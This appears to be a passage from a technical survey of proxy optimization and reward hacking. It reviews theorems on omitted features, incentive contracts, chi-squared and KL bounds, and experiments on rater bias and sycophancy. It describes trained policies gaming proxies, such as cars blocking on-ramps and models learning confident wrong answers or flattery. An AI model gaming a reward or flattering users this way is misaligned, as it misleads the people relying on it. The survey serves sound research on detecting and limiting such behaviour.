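Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles in some state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state. To see why, suppose one of these features were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the system could spend on a feature in the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the process had not reached the highest feasible proxy score. This holds however much people care about the unmentioned feature, because the system accepts any loss elsewhere in exchange for any gain in the proxy, however small.

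In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the proof requires only that the proxy increase with its own features. The proof therefore also applies to a proxy that correlates with true value but shares no features with it. If we value only learning and the proxy is test scores alone, learning falls to its lower bound as long as the two compete for the same budget.

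### Happiness and beauty

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has both features at 3.32, for a value of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is therefore x alone, maximizing the proxy gives an x of about 4.25 and a y of zero.

The next table shows the process starting from (3, 3), assuming that the optimizer gives up beauty only when it can't otherwise increase happiness. The last column shows the rate at which it must trade beauty for more happiness.

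| Happiness | Beauty | True value | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | None |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

The first gains in happiness require no loss of beauty because the starting state does not use the whole budget. After that, every trade of beauty for happiness lowers true value, at an accelerating rate. The last quarter unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty.

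When the process starts at (2, 2), it reaches the same final state, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25. An evaluator who compared only the start and end would call this a modest success. But the process passes through (4, 2), where true value is 6, so stopping there would have raised it eight times as much.

### The condition for unlimited loss

Neither process can lose much, since beauty cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, for when the loss can become arbitrarily large. It requires that, for every v, the set of states that are within budget and have a true value of at least v is compact when the features' lower bounds are ignored. This means that the set is closed and that every feature is bounded within it. Loosely, changing the features far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the true value low.

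The happiness example meets this condition. The budget keeps both features below 4.33, so neither can be lower than v − 4.33 in a state worth at least v.

If Compactness holds, then for any proxy that omits a feature and any level v, true value ends at or below v if the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough. The proof resembles the earlier one. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least v, one has the highest proxy score. If the bound is low enough, the optimizer can lower the omitted feature further from there and raise the proxy. Since no state worth at least v has a higher proxy score, the new state must be worth less than v. In the happiness example, lowering the bound on beauty from 0 to −1 lowers the final true value from 4.25 to 3.29, and a bound of −10 lowers it to −5.68.

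The converse of the theorem also holds, so if Compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids unlimited loss. Neth illustrates this with a budget of x + y at most 5 and a true value of x + 2y. If the proxy is y, each unit moved from x to y doubles in worth, so true value keeps rising wherever the lower bounds are. If the proxy is x, each unit moved from y to x reduces true value by one, and the loss has no limit as the lower bound on y falls. A designer who knows only that Compactness fails therefore cannot tell whether a particular proxy avoids unlimited loss.

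### Neth's objections and his two conditions

The first of Neth's two objections is that Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. It holds in the happiness example, yet optimizing the proxy from (2, 2) leaves the world better than before, because beauty reaches its lower bound before the damage outweighs the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low enough bound among their requirements, but in their introduction they claim without this condition that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy from any starting state eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. The omission matters in practice because many real features have natural floors, such as zero hours of music lessons.

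The second objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every measure of true value that is bounded below. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This changes neither the ranking of states nor what the optimizer does, but Compactness now fails. A condition that depends on how we number the outcomes doesn't explain well why the optimizer makes things worse. It is still the right kind of condition for a question about unlimited loss, since that question makes sense only on a scale with no lower bound.

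He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one.

Optimization drives all unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never reaches the best state, and under Actual Balance it ends in a state worse than the starting one. The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance from either start, because the best state has y at 3.32. It satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3), because states without beauty are worth at most 4.25, while (3, 3) is worth 6 and the other start is worth 4.

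Neth also calculates the loss compared with the best feasible state, which is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The designer should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.4 units of value to measure beauty and optimize the full sum. Compared with the status quo, value falls by 1.75 if the starting state is (3, 3) and rises by 0.25 if it is (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem on lower bounds describes the final state, and Actual Balance requires all such states to be worse than the present. Its merit is that people can often judge it without mathematics, for example by asking whether a school with no music, discussion or play would be worse than the present one, however high its test scores. Neth thinks the answer to such questions is usually yes, because the present state of the world tends to be at least somewhat well-rounded.

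### Improvements that cost nothing

In an online discussion, one reader called the theorem on lower bounds unsurprising and perhaps misleading. Once resources are fully and efficiently used, more of one thing obviously means less of another. The reader took the model to assume that this is true everywhere, which would rule out efficiency gains and mutually beneficial deals. For instance, people who sleep on the floor for no reason could be better off in their beds without making anyone worse off, and negotiators can sometimes avert a war.

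Another reader replied that in reality every improvement uses some resource, since even a computation uses energy. After the first reader clarified the point, the second agreed that assuming a limited budget is very different from assuming that every improvement uses resources, and wished the two assumptions had been kept separate.

The objection is overstated, because the model allows some features to improve without others getting worse. In the happiness example, moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) raises both features and stays within the resource limit. Higher states use more resources, but this matters only once the limit is reached. The theorem concerns what an optimizer does after such improvements run out.

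A more questionable assumption is that lowering one feature always allows another to increase. Sometimes a measured good depends on an unmeasured one. A shop that maximizes sales may need satisfied customers to come back, and a factory that maximizes output may need rested workers. Giving up the unmeasured good would then lower the proxy, so a capable optimizer would keep some of it, but only as much as it needs to maximize the proxy, which may be less than people want. The proof fails in such cases because the cost function no longer increases with every feature.

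### The omitted feature as an error

The happiness example translates directly into the terms of the earlier sections. True value V is x + y and the proxy U is x, so the error is −y. Its covariance with true value is

−Var(y) − Cov(x, y).

If happiness and beauty are unrelated, this equals −Var(y), which is already negative. Omitting a valuable feature therefore makes error and value negatively correlated even without any competition for resources. Competition determines whether the proxy still works, because the covariance of proxy and value is

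Var(x) + Cov(x, y).

This is negative when Cov(x, y) < −Var(x), meaning that an extra unit of happiness goes with an average loss of more than one unit of beauty. For jointly normal variables, this is equivalent to c < −a, the condition under which selection lowers value.

The next table assumes that x and y are jointly normal, with variances of 1 and 4 respectively. It shows the gains for each standard deviation by which selection raises the proxy.

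| Cov(x, y) | Correlation of value and error | True gain | Gain under the independent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.94 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0 | −0.89 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| −0.5 | −0.88 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| −1 | −0.87 | 0 | 1.1 |
| −1.5 | −0.88 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

The correlation between value and error hardly changes across the rows, and it is most negative where the proxy works best. In the first row, happiness and beauty are positively correlated, so selecting for one also tends to increase the other. To tell whether an omitted feature will cause trouble, an evaluator therefore needs to examine how it varies with the measured features.

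Candidates can also be drawn evenly from all the states within Neth's budget, whose average true value is about 3.8. Among states with a given x, the average rises to 5.1 near x = 3.7 and falls to 4.25 at the highest x, so the true gain tends to about 0.4 as selection becomes very strong. Under the independent benchmark, the highest proxy scores require the highest true values, so the average tends to 6.64 and the gain to 2.8. The budget removes most of the gain but does not turn it into a loss, because a random state is much worse than (3, 3).

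### Paths, rates and noise

The theorems for the resource model describe only where optimization ends. Unlike the statistical models, they do not give the gain for a particular number of draws or training steps, and Neth acknowledges that they imply nothing about rates without further assumptions about the path. The table for the start at (3, 3) makes one such assumption, that the optimizer does not waste beauty. If it may waste any amount, value can collapse immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who wants a guarantee against every possible path can do no better than switch the system off at once.

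Ruling out waste gives better results. A feature's sensitivity is the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. If the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivities, a small enough increase in the proxy also raises true value, provided no budget is wasted. Spending more on a feature usually lowers its sensitivity, so the improvement is only local. Once the improvement ends, the designer has to change the proxy or stop increasing it.

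Another remedy is to prevent the system from changing the unmentioned features. The error −y is then constant, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. From (3, 3), the process would stop at a true value of 6.58 instead of continuing to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best feasible state. At each step, the designer holds all features fixed except the most and least sensitive, and lets the system trade between those two.

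Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure each feature and its sensitivity, in which case there would be little need for a proxy. He prefers to stop optimizing when true value starts to fall. That requires knowing only the direction of change, which can still be hard to determine if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

The proxy also measures its own features without noise, so no candidate scores well because of measurement error. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value, which allows for uncertain outcomes but not for errors in the score. If scores were noisy, an optimizer might waste much of its effort on the heavy-tailed errors described in the previous section before it exhausted the unmeasured features.

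### Bonuses that draw effort away

Economists had studied the same conflict much earlier, for employers and workers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying AI rewards as closely related to the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, sets incentives for an agent whose actions are hard to observe. The incentive models add measurement noise to the resource model, and a bonus whose size represents how much pressure the employer applies.

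*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard reference. It opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in writing and speaking.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the employer can measure with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher does some of each without a bonus. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. Let m be the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. Then the best bonus is

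(B₁ − mB₂) / (1 + a term for risk).

The risk term grows with the noise in the test and with the teacher's dislike of an uncertain income. It makes the best bonus smaller but cannot change its sign, which depends only on the numerator. If basic skills are worth 1 per unit of effort, thinking is worth 2 and m is 0.8, the numerator is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The employer would then like to penalize high scores, even though basic skills are valuable and even if the test measures them perfectly. Since teachers can usually lower their students' scores without effort, such a penalty would achieve nothing, and the best feasible bonus is zero. If m is negative, because teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, the best bonus is larger than it would be without the second task.

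The effect is most extreme when the worker cares only about total hours and not about how they are divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor who is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. The homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, the contractor gives up some pay for each hour spent on detail, and so spends none. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The unmeasured good falls to its lower bound, as in the resource model, but here even the smallest bonus is enough to cause this. The sudden drop depends on the contractor being completely indifferent between the two kinds of work, and a contractor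 who took pride in the details would give them up more gradually.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the theory to explain why bonuses are rarer than simpler models predict. McDonald's and Burger King, for example, owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits. In the theory, a franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they also own it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

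This pattern fits the theory but tests it only indirectly, because it shows what companies chose and not what a bonus would have done. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer another explanation for the lack of punctuality clauses in home remodelling, that homeowners often change the design, which would void the clause. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, found that a more distorted measure may call for a larger bonus rather than a smaller one when workers also care about their careers and expect good results to lead to higher targets.

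Instead of changing the bonus, employers can divide tasks between workers so that measured and unmeasured tasks don't compete for the same person's time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to another worker, with weak incentives. A teacher who taught only basic skills could receive a large bonus without taking time from discussion.

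### The angle between score and value

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, risk and distortion. Risk reflects the noise in the measure. Distortion reflects how far the actions that raise the measure differ from those that raise true value. It depends on the angle between two vectors, one listing the effect of each kind of effort on true value and the other listing the effects on the measure. A worker who gets a bonus based on the measure shifts effort in the direction of the second vector. If effort becomes more tiring at the same steady rate for every task, the resulting change in true value is proportional to the cosine of the angle. The change is positive below 90 degrees, zero at 90 and negative above.

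Suppose a teacher can change the weekly hours spent on ordinary lessons and on coaching for the test. An extra hour of lessons adds 1 to both the score and true value. An extra hour of coaching adds 2 to the score but subtracts 2 from true value, because it replaces class discussions that are worth more. The arrow for true value is (1, −2) and the one for the score is (1, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 1 − 4 = −3. Both arrows have length √5, so the cosine is −3/5 and the angle is about 127 degrees.

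Suppose the teacher's personal cost is half the sum of the squared changes in hours. A bonus of 1 per point then leads the teacher to add one hour of lessons and two of coaching, which raises the score by 5 and lowers true value by 3. Doubling the bonus doubles both changes. If an hour of coaching added only 0.5 to the score, the bonus would leave true value unchanged, and the angle between the gradients of the score and true value would be exactly 90 degrees.

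With the same costs and no risk, the best bonus achieves a share of the possible benefit equal to the square of the cosine of the angle, so a measure can still be poor when the angle is smaller. If coaching adds 0.25 to the score, for example, the angle is about 77 degrees. A bonus then raises true value, but even the best one achieves less than 5% of what a bonus based on true value would.

The cosine equals the correlation between score and true value if teachers vary their lessons and coaching independently and by equal amounts. Existing differences between teachers may be very different. For example, if all teachers coached equally before the bonus and differed only in the hours they gave to lessons, scores and true values would correlate perfectly, and a school that hired the highest scorers would get the best teachers.

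If the school then pays a bonus of 1 per point, every teacher's score rises by 5 and every teacher's true value falls by 3. Score and true value are still perfectly correlated among teachers, so comparing teachers with each other, before or after the change, would not reveal the harm. To detect it, the school would need a measure of learning other than the score, and would have to compare students' learning over time or with that of students whose teachers received no bonus.

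## Bounds on the loss when the dependence is unknown

Every model so far specifies which candidates have the large errors. A real selector rarely knows this, and comparing candidates may not reveal it. But some limits on the loss hold however errors are paired with values, and a little information about the proxy tightens them.

### The worst fraction

An employer who hires 10 of 1,000 applicants cannot do worse than hire the 10 worst. In general, if a selector keeps a fraction p of the candidates, the average V of those kept is at least the average V of the fraction p with the lowest V.

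One can prove this by comparing the selected group with an equally large group of the candidates with the lowest V, after removing anyone who belongs to both. Everyone left in the selected group has a V at least as high as anyone left in the other group, so the selected group's average V cannot be lower. The proof does not use the proxy, so the result holds for any errors and any dependence.

If V is normal, the lowest 1% of values average 2.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the 1% selected by the proxy cannot average less than that. If the proxy selects the top 10%, the lower bound is 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. In best-of-n, the chosen draw is at least as good as the worst of the n draws. With 100 normal draws, the worst is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean.

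In two earlier models, selecting on the proxy gives an average true value close to this floor. In the example with an exponential goal and a coupled error, the density of V near zero is about 1, so the lowest fraction p of values lie roughly between 0 and p and average p/2. The top fraction p by proxy have an average value of about p, twice the floor. In the model V = W − 0.2X, the floor approaches −0.3 · p^(−1/3), the same as the average in the top fraction p. Very strong selection on that proxy is therefore about as harmful as choosing the candidates with the lowest true values.

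When errors are small, they give a tighter bound on the loss. The selected group scores at least as high on average as the whole population, so any fall in its average value requires an equal or larger rise in its average error. That rise cannot exceed the difference between the average of the largest fraction p of errors and the mean error. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, hiring the top 1% by score can lower average value by at most 2.67 points, however bad the worst applicants are.

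A similar comparison can rule out a loss. Suppose the true value V and the error X are each normal, though not necessarily jointly, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. The 1% with the highest true values have an average proxy score at least 2.67(σ_V − σ_X) above the mean, even if they also have the lowest errors. The 1% selected by the proxy have an average score at least as high, and their errors contribute at most 2.67σ_X to it. Their average true value is therefore at least 2.67(σ_V − 2σ_X) above the mean, which is a gain if σ_X is less than half of σ_V.

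### A guarantee from the correlation

With larger errors, guaranteeing a gain requires some information about how the errors are paired with true values. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses only the correlation r between proxy and true value before optimization. It compares an optimized policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random) with a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. Its definition of a proxy requires r to be positive under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

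Measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The theorem is then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (w − 1)² over the base policy's answers, where w is the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. The new policy must never give an answer that the base policy never gives, since w would then be infinite.

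The proof takes three steps:

- Let D be the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized value. Under the base policy, D has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
- Under the new policy, the mean of D is the original average of (w − 1)D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).
- The new mean of D also equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

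The proof restricts the error only by requiring r to be positive. For example, the theorem covers the earlier normal case in which value has a correlation of −0.25 with the error but +0.25 with the proxy.

The guarantee is weak when r is small. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so the bound is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², or about r/2 times √χ² for small r. (The paper describes the bound as decreasing in r, but the factor in its lemma increases with r.) The bound is positive only if the correlation between w and the proxy exceeds √(1 − r²), so when r is small, w must rise almost linearly with the proxy. In the four-answer example, r is about 0.16, so the correlation must exceed 0.988.

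Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The bound comes from splitting V into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The part of w − 1 that is linear in the proxy does not change the remainder's mean, so any change comes from the rest of w − 1, which has mean square χ² − (proxy gain)². The bound is the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r to the proxy.

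The table applies both bounds to best-of-n in the four-answer example, converted back to points of V.

| n | True gain | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Floor from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.045 | +0.028 | +0.041 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| 8 | −0.61 | −1.72 | −0.61 |
| 16 | −1.28 | −4.91 | −1.30 |

The first bound guarantees a gain of only 0.028 here with two draws, and it doesn't guarantee any gain with three or more. By n = 16 it is useless, because it doesn't rule out even the loss of 2.6 that would come from a model that gave only confident wrong answers. The sharper bound nearly equals the true result at n = 8 and n = 16, so no other set of rater errors with the same correlation, proxy gain and χ² could do much more damage.

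The first bound can be useless even when the correlation is positive. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a decision problem in which some policy improves both proxy and true reward, but no permitted policy has a positive bound. A developer who maximizes the bound in such a problem ends up with the base policy, which is safe but does not increase true reward.

### Experiments with a chi-squared penalty

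The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in four simulated control tasks and in RLHF. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was minus total commuting time. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

They also varied what the penalty applied to. RLHF usually penalizes changes in the actions a model takes in a given situation. Small changes can add up over time, as when a controller gives slightly less insulin at each step until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy visits, accounts for this drift. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt.

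The table gives median true rewards over five runs, each at the best penalty strength that the team tried.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
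| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended with lower true reward than its base policy, although the proxy had correlated positively with true reward in all five tasks. Adding the χ² penalty on occupancy measures brought every policy above its base policy. Penalizing occupancy measures rather than actions made the most difference in the glucose task, where penalizing actions brought no improvement. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In RLHF, the difference was 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, and "true reward" there meant the score of a larger reward model. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on visited states scored −10.24, better than any χ² penalty.

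Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues make this objection and instead train against the worst true reward that their bound allows. They report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in the same five tasks, with comparable true rewards. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it maximizes the worst-case reward.

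Their method still needs a value for r. They tried several, kept the one with the best worst-case result and ended up with values from 0.3 to 0.9. This doesn't measure the real correlation, and the guarantee fails if the assumed r is higher than the real one. They also found that the original method trained its estimate of w too little, so its policies still reached situations that the base policy never visited. A correlation measured under the base policy gives no information about true value in those situations.

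### Cautious selection among answers

The simplest cautious selector is a quantilizer, which Laidlaw and colleagues list among earlier remedies. It picks at random from the top fraction p of candidates instead of picking the best one. Drawing more candidates at a fixed p does not increase optimization pressure, and any kind of harm is at most 1/p times as frequent as it would be if the selector picked at random from all candidates.

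*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) does something similar with a χ² penalty. Its method chooses among sampled answers so as to approximate the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus β times half of χ². (A larger β here means *less* pressure.) As long as no answer's probability reaches zero, the solution multiplies each probability by

w = 1 + (U − average U)/β.

The weight grows linearly with the score, unlike in exponential reweighting. The true gain is therefore exactly Cov(U, V)/β, so any proxy that correlates positively with value gives a gain, even if its errors depend negatively on value.

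In the four-answer example, the covariance is 0.19, and the linear rule reduces the probability of hedged wrong answers to zero at β = 2.35. Expected V is then 0.60 + 0.19/2.35, or about 0.68. With the same flawed approval scores, best-of-two reaches 0.645 and exponential reweighting reaches at most 0.613. Optimizing past this point with the linear rule lowers expected V, so the developer still has to stop in time.

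Pessimism can also mean marking down answers whose scores are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this for best-of-n in a model where true and estimated reward are both linear functions of normally distributed features. The estimate may put weight on the wrong features, so error and value can have any covariance. Because they are jointly normal, ordinary best-of-n does harm only if estimated and true reward are negatively correlated. Marking down uncertain answers can help only if the uncertainty estimate is high for the answers that the reward model overrates.

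### Why a KL penalty gives no such guarantee

KL divergence is the average of ln w under the new policy, and χ² is the average of w − 1, where w is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Making an answer a million times more likely therefore adds about 14 per unit of new probability to KL, but about a million to χ². Kwa and colleagues use this difference to construct policies with an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence.

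Suppose scores under the base policy start at 1 and exceed x with probability x^(−3). A second policy raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to 10/t and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Scores above t average 1.5t, so the mean score rises by about 15 whatever t is.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | Rise in mean score | KL | χ² |
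|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of w above the threshold. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero. Raising the probability to 1,000/t would increase the mean score by 1,500, and the divergence would still tend to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any chosen proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. They extend the result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

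The construction does not assume independence, so its effect on true value V depends on the answers with extreme scores. Negative dependence can turn zero gain into a loss. But if V is light-tailed, a second theorem shows that expected V returns to its starting point as KL tends to zero, under any dependence. For normal V, the mean can move by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, which is 0.55 in the first row of the table and 0.02 in the last.

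If V has a heavy lower tail, the harm need not vanish. In the model V = W − 0.2X, each point of score gained from extreme answers lowers value by about 0.25 points. Raising the mean score by 15 in this way lowers expected V by about 3.75, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the errors were independent of value, the same procedure would leave expected V almost unchanged.

These theorems show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring texts in one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Giving the best text they found a 1% probability would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that the model's reward was not heavy-tailed enough for the construction to be worthwhile.

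Even with light tails, a KL penalty can allow a large loss of true value. In the four-answer example, exponential reweighting at β = 1 has a KL of only 0.66 and lowers expected V by 0.37. If V is normally distributed, the bound at a KL of 10 allows expected V to fall by 4.5 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they think dependence between error and true value explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall under strong optimization.

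### Penalizing a known kind of error

A developer who knows which feature is associated with the errors can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues do this for agreement with a user's false belief. They look for a policy that agrees no more often than the base policy and is otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy RLHF would have produced.

The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer and optimize as before. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the base policy's agreeing answers, where r is now the reward, and let m₀ be the same average among its corrections. The penalty is

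λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. It multiplies the average weight of agreeing answers by e^(−βλ), which equals m₀/m₁, so both groups end up with the same average weight and keep their original shares. Within each group, optimization still favours the answers with higher rewards.

The same formula works for any harmful feature that a developer can detect. In the four-answer example at β = 1, it gives a penalty of 1.86 points for confident wrong answers. With this penalty, the share of these answers stays at 5%, and expected V rises from 0.60 to 0.84 because optimization still removes the hedged wrong answers. Without the penalty, expected V falls to 0.23.

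The right penalty λ depends on the pressure β. It is close to the difference between the two groups' average rewards when β is small, and approaches the difference between their highest rewards as β increases. In the four-answer example, λ falls from 2.8 to 1, so a penalty set at small β is larger than necessary at large β. If agreeing answers had ordinary rewards on average but a few very high ones, λ would have to grow with β, and a penalty set at small β would then be too low.

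Shapira and colleagues also derive a version of the penalty with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. It is easier to use than a separate penalty for each prompt, but it prevents an increase in agreement only on average. Neither version removes the sycophancy that the base policy already has. They did not test the penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

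The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest asking another language model to judge it, training a small classifier, or reading it from the model's internal activations. They warn that agreement is often implicit, and that optimization may exploit the detector's systematic mistakes. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer must also know whether that belief is true.

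Suppose a detector misses one in ten of the confident wrong answers in the four-answer example. The missed answers make up only 0.5% of the total, but they keep the highest approval score, 8. With the same penalty of 1.86, best-of-64 selects a confident wrong answer 27% of the time, compared with 96% without the penalty. With 500 draws, the share rises to 92%.

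## Experiments on raters, reward models and trained systems

Confident wrong answers come to dominate in the four-answer example because the hypothetical rater scores them highest. Real raters and reward models may behave differently. Some experiments show that raters or models overrate bad answers more than good ones, and a few show that bad answers get higher scores than good ones. Others show only that training on approval raised approval and left correctness roughly unchanged.

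Overrating bad answers more than good ones is almost unavoidable when verdicts are yes or no. Count a correct answer as V = 1 and a wrong one as V = 0, and count approval U in the same way. A mistaken verdict then has an error of −1 on a correct answer and +1 on a wrong one, so error and value are negatively correlated for every fallible rater. If a share q of the answers is correct, and raters approve a share h of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

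Cov(X, V) = −q(1 − q)(1 − h + f) and Cov(U, V) = q(1 − q)(h − f).

A rater who approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones makes errors that are negatively correlated with correctness, but is still a useful judge. A high rate of false approvals is therefore weak evidence that selection does harm, unless we also know how often the same raters approve correct answers.

### Raters judging fixed answers

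People often miss factual errors, especially in assertive text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of 1,500 outputs, another marked the errors in them, and a third rated their tone. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Compared with these checks, the crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones.

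In one comparison, the crowdworkers mistakenly reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without any instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious outputs, apparently because those outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

Quality ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may sound more assertive. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

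These results support the claim that raters overrate answers with hidden mistakes. They do not establish that overall ratings fall as true value rises, because a cautious answer with fewer errors may also be less useful. At least one of the raters' stylistic preferences favored more accurate answers. They gave higher ratings to complex language, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex outputs.

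Raters can dislike doubt without preferring certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people 106 trivia questions each, with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on both confident openings and plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, but on doubtful openings only about 10% of the time. Expressing certainty therefore increased reliance very little compared with a plain statement. The team also examined the preference data that developers use for training and found a bias against expressions of uncertainty.

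Whether penalising hedging does harm depends on when models hedge. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine language models, using many prompts. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. A rater who marked down the doubtful answers would have favoured the more accurate ones. The penalty becomes harmful when a model learns during training to give the same wrong answers without hedging.

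In a game with 50 questions and feedback after each one, the team included five confident wrong answers among the first 20. Participants who saw them scored lower than those who saw no misleading answers, even in later rounds, when the system's confidence was reliable again.

### Ratings of agreement and flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on how people rate a system that agrees with them. Participants read or took part in conversations about conflicts with other people. They rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average in both settings, and they trusted the sycophantic model more. The same answers made them less willing to repair the relationship. If that counts as a loss of true value, the worse answers got the higher ratings, and selecting for higher ratings would do harm from the start.

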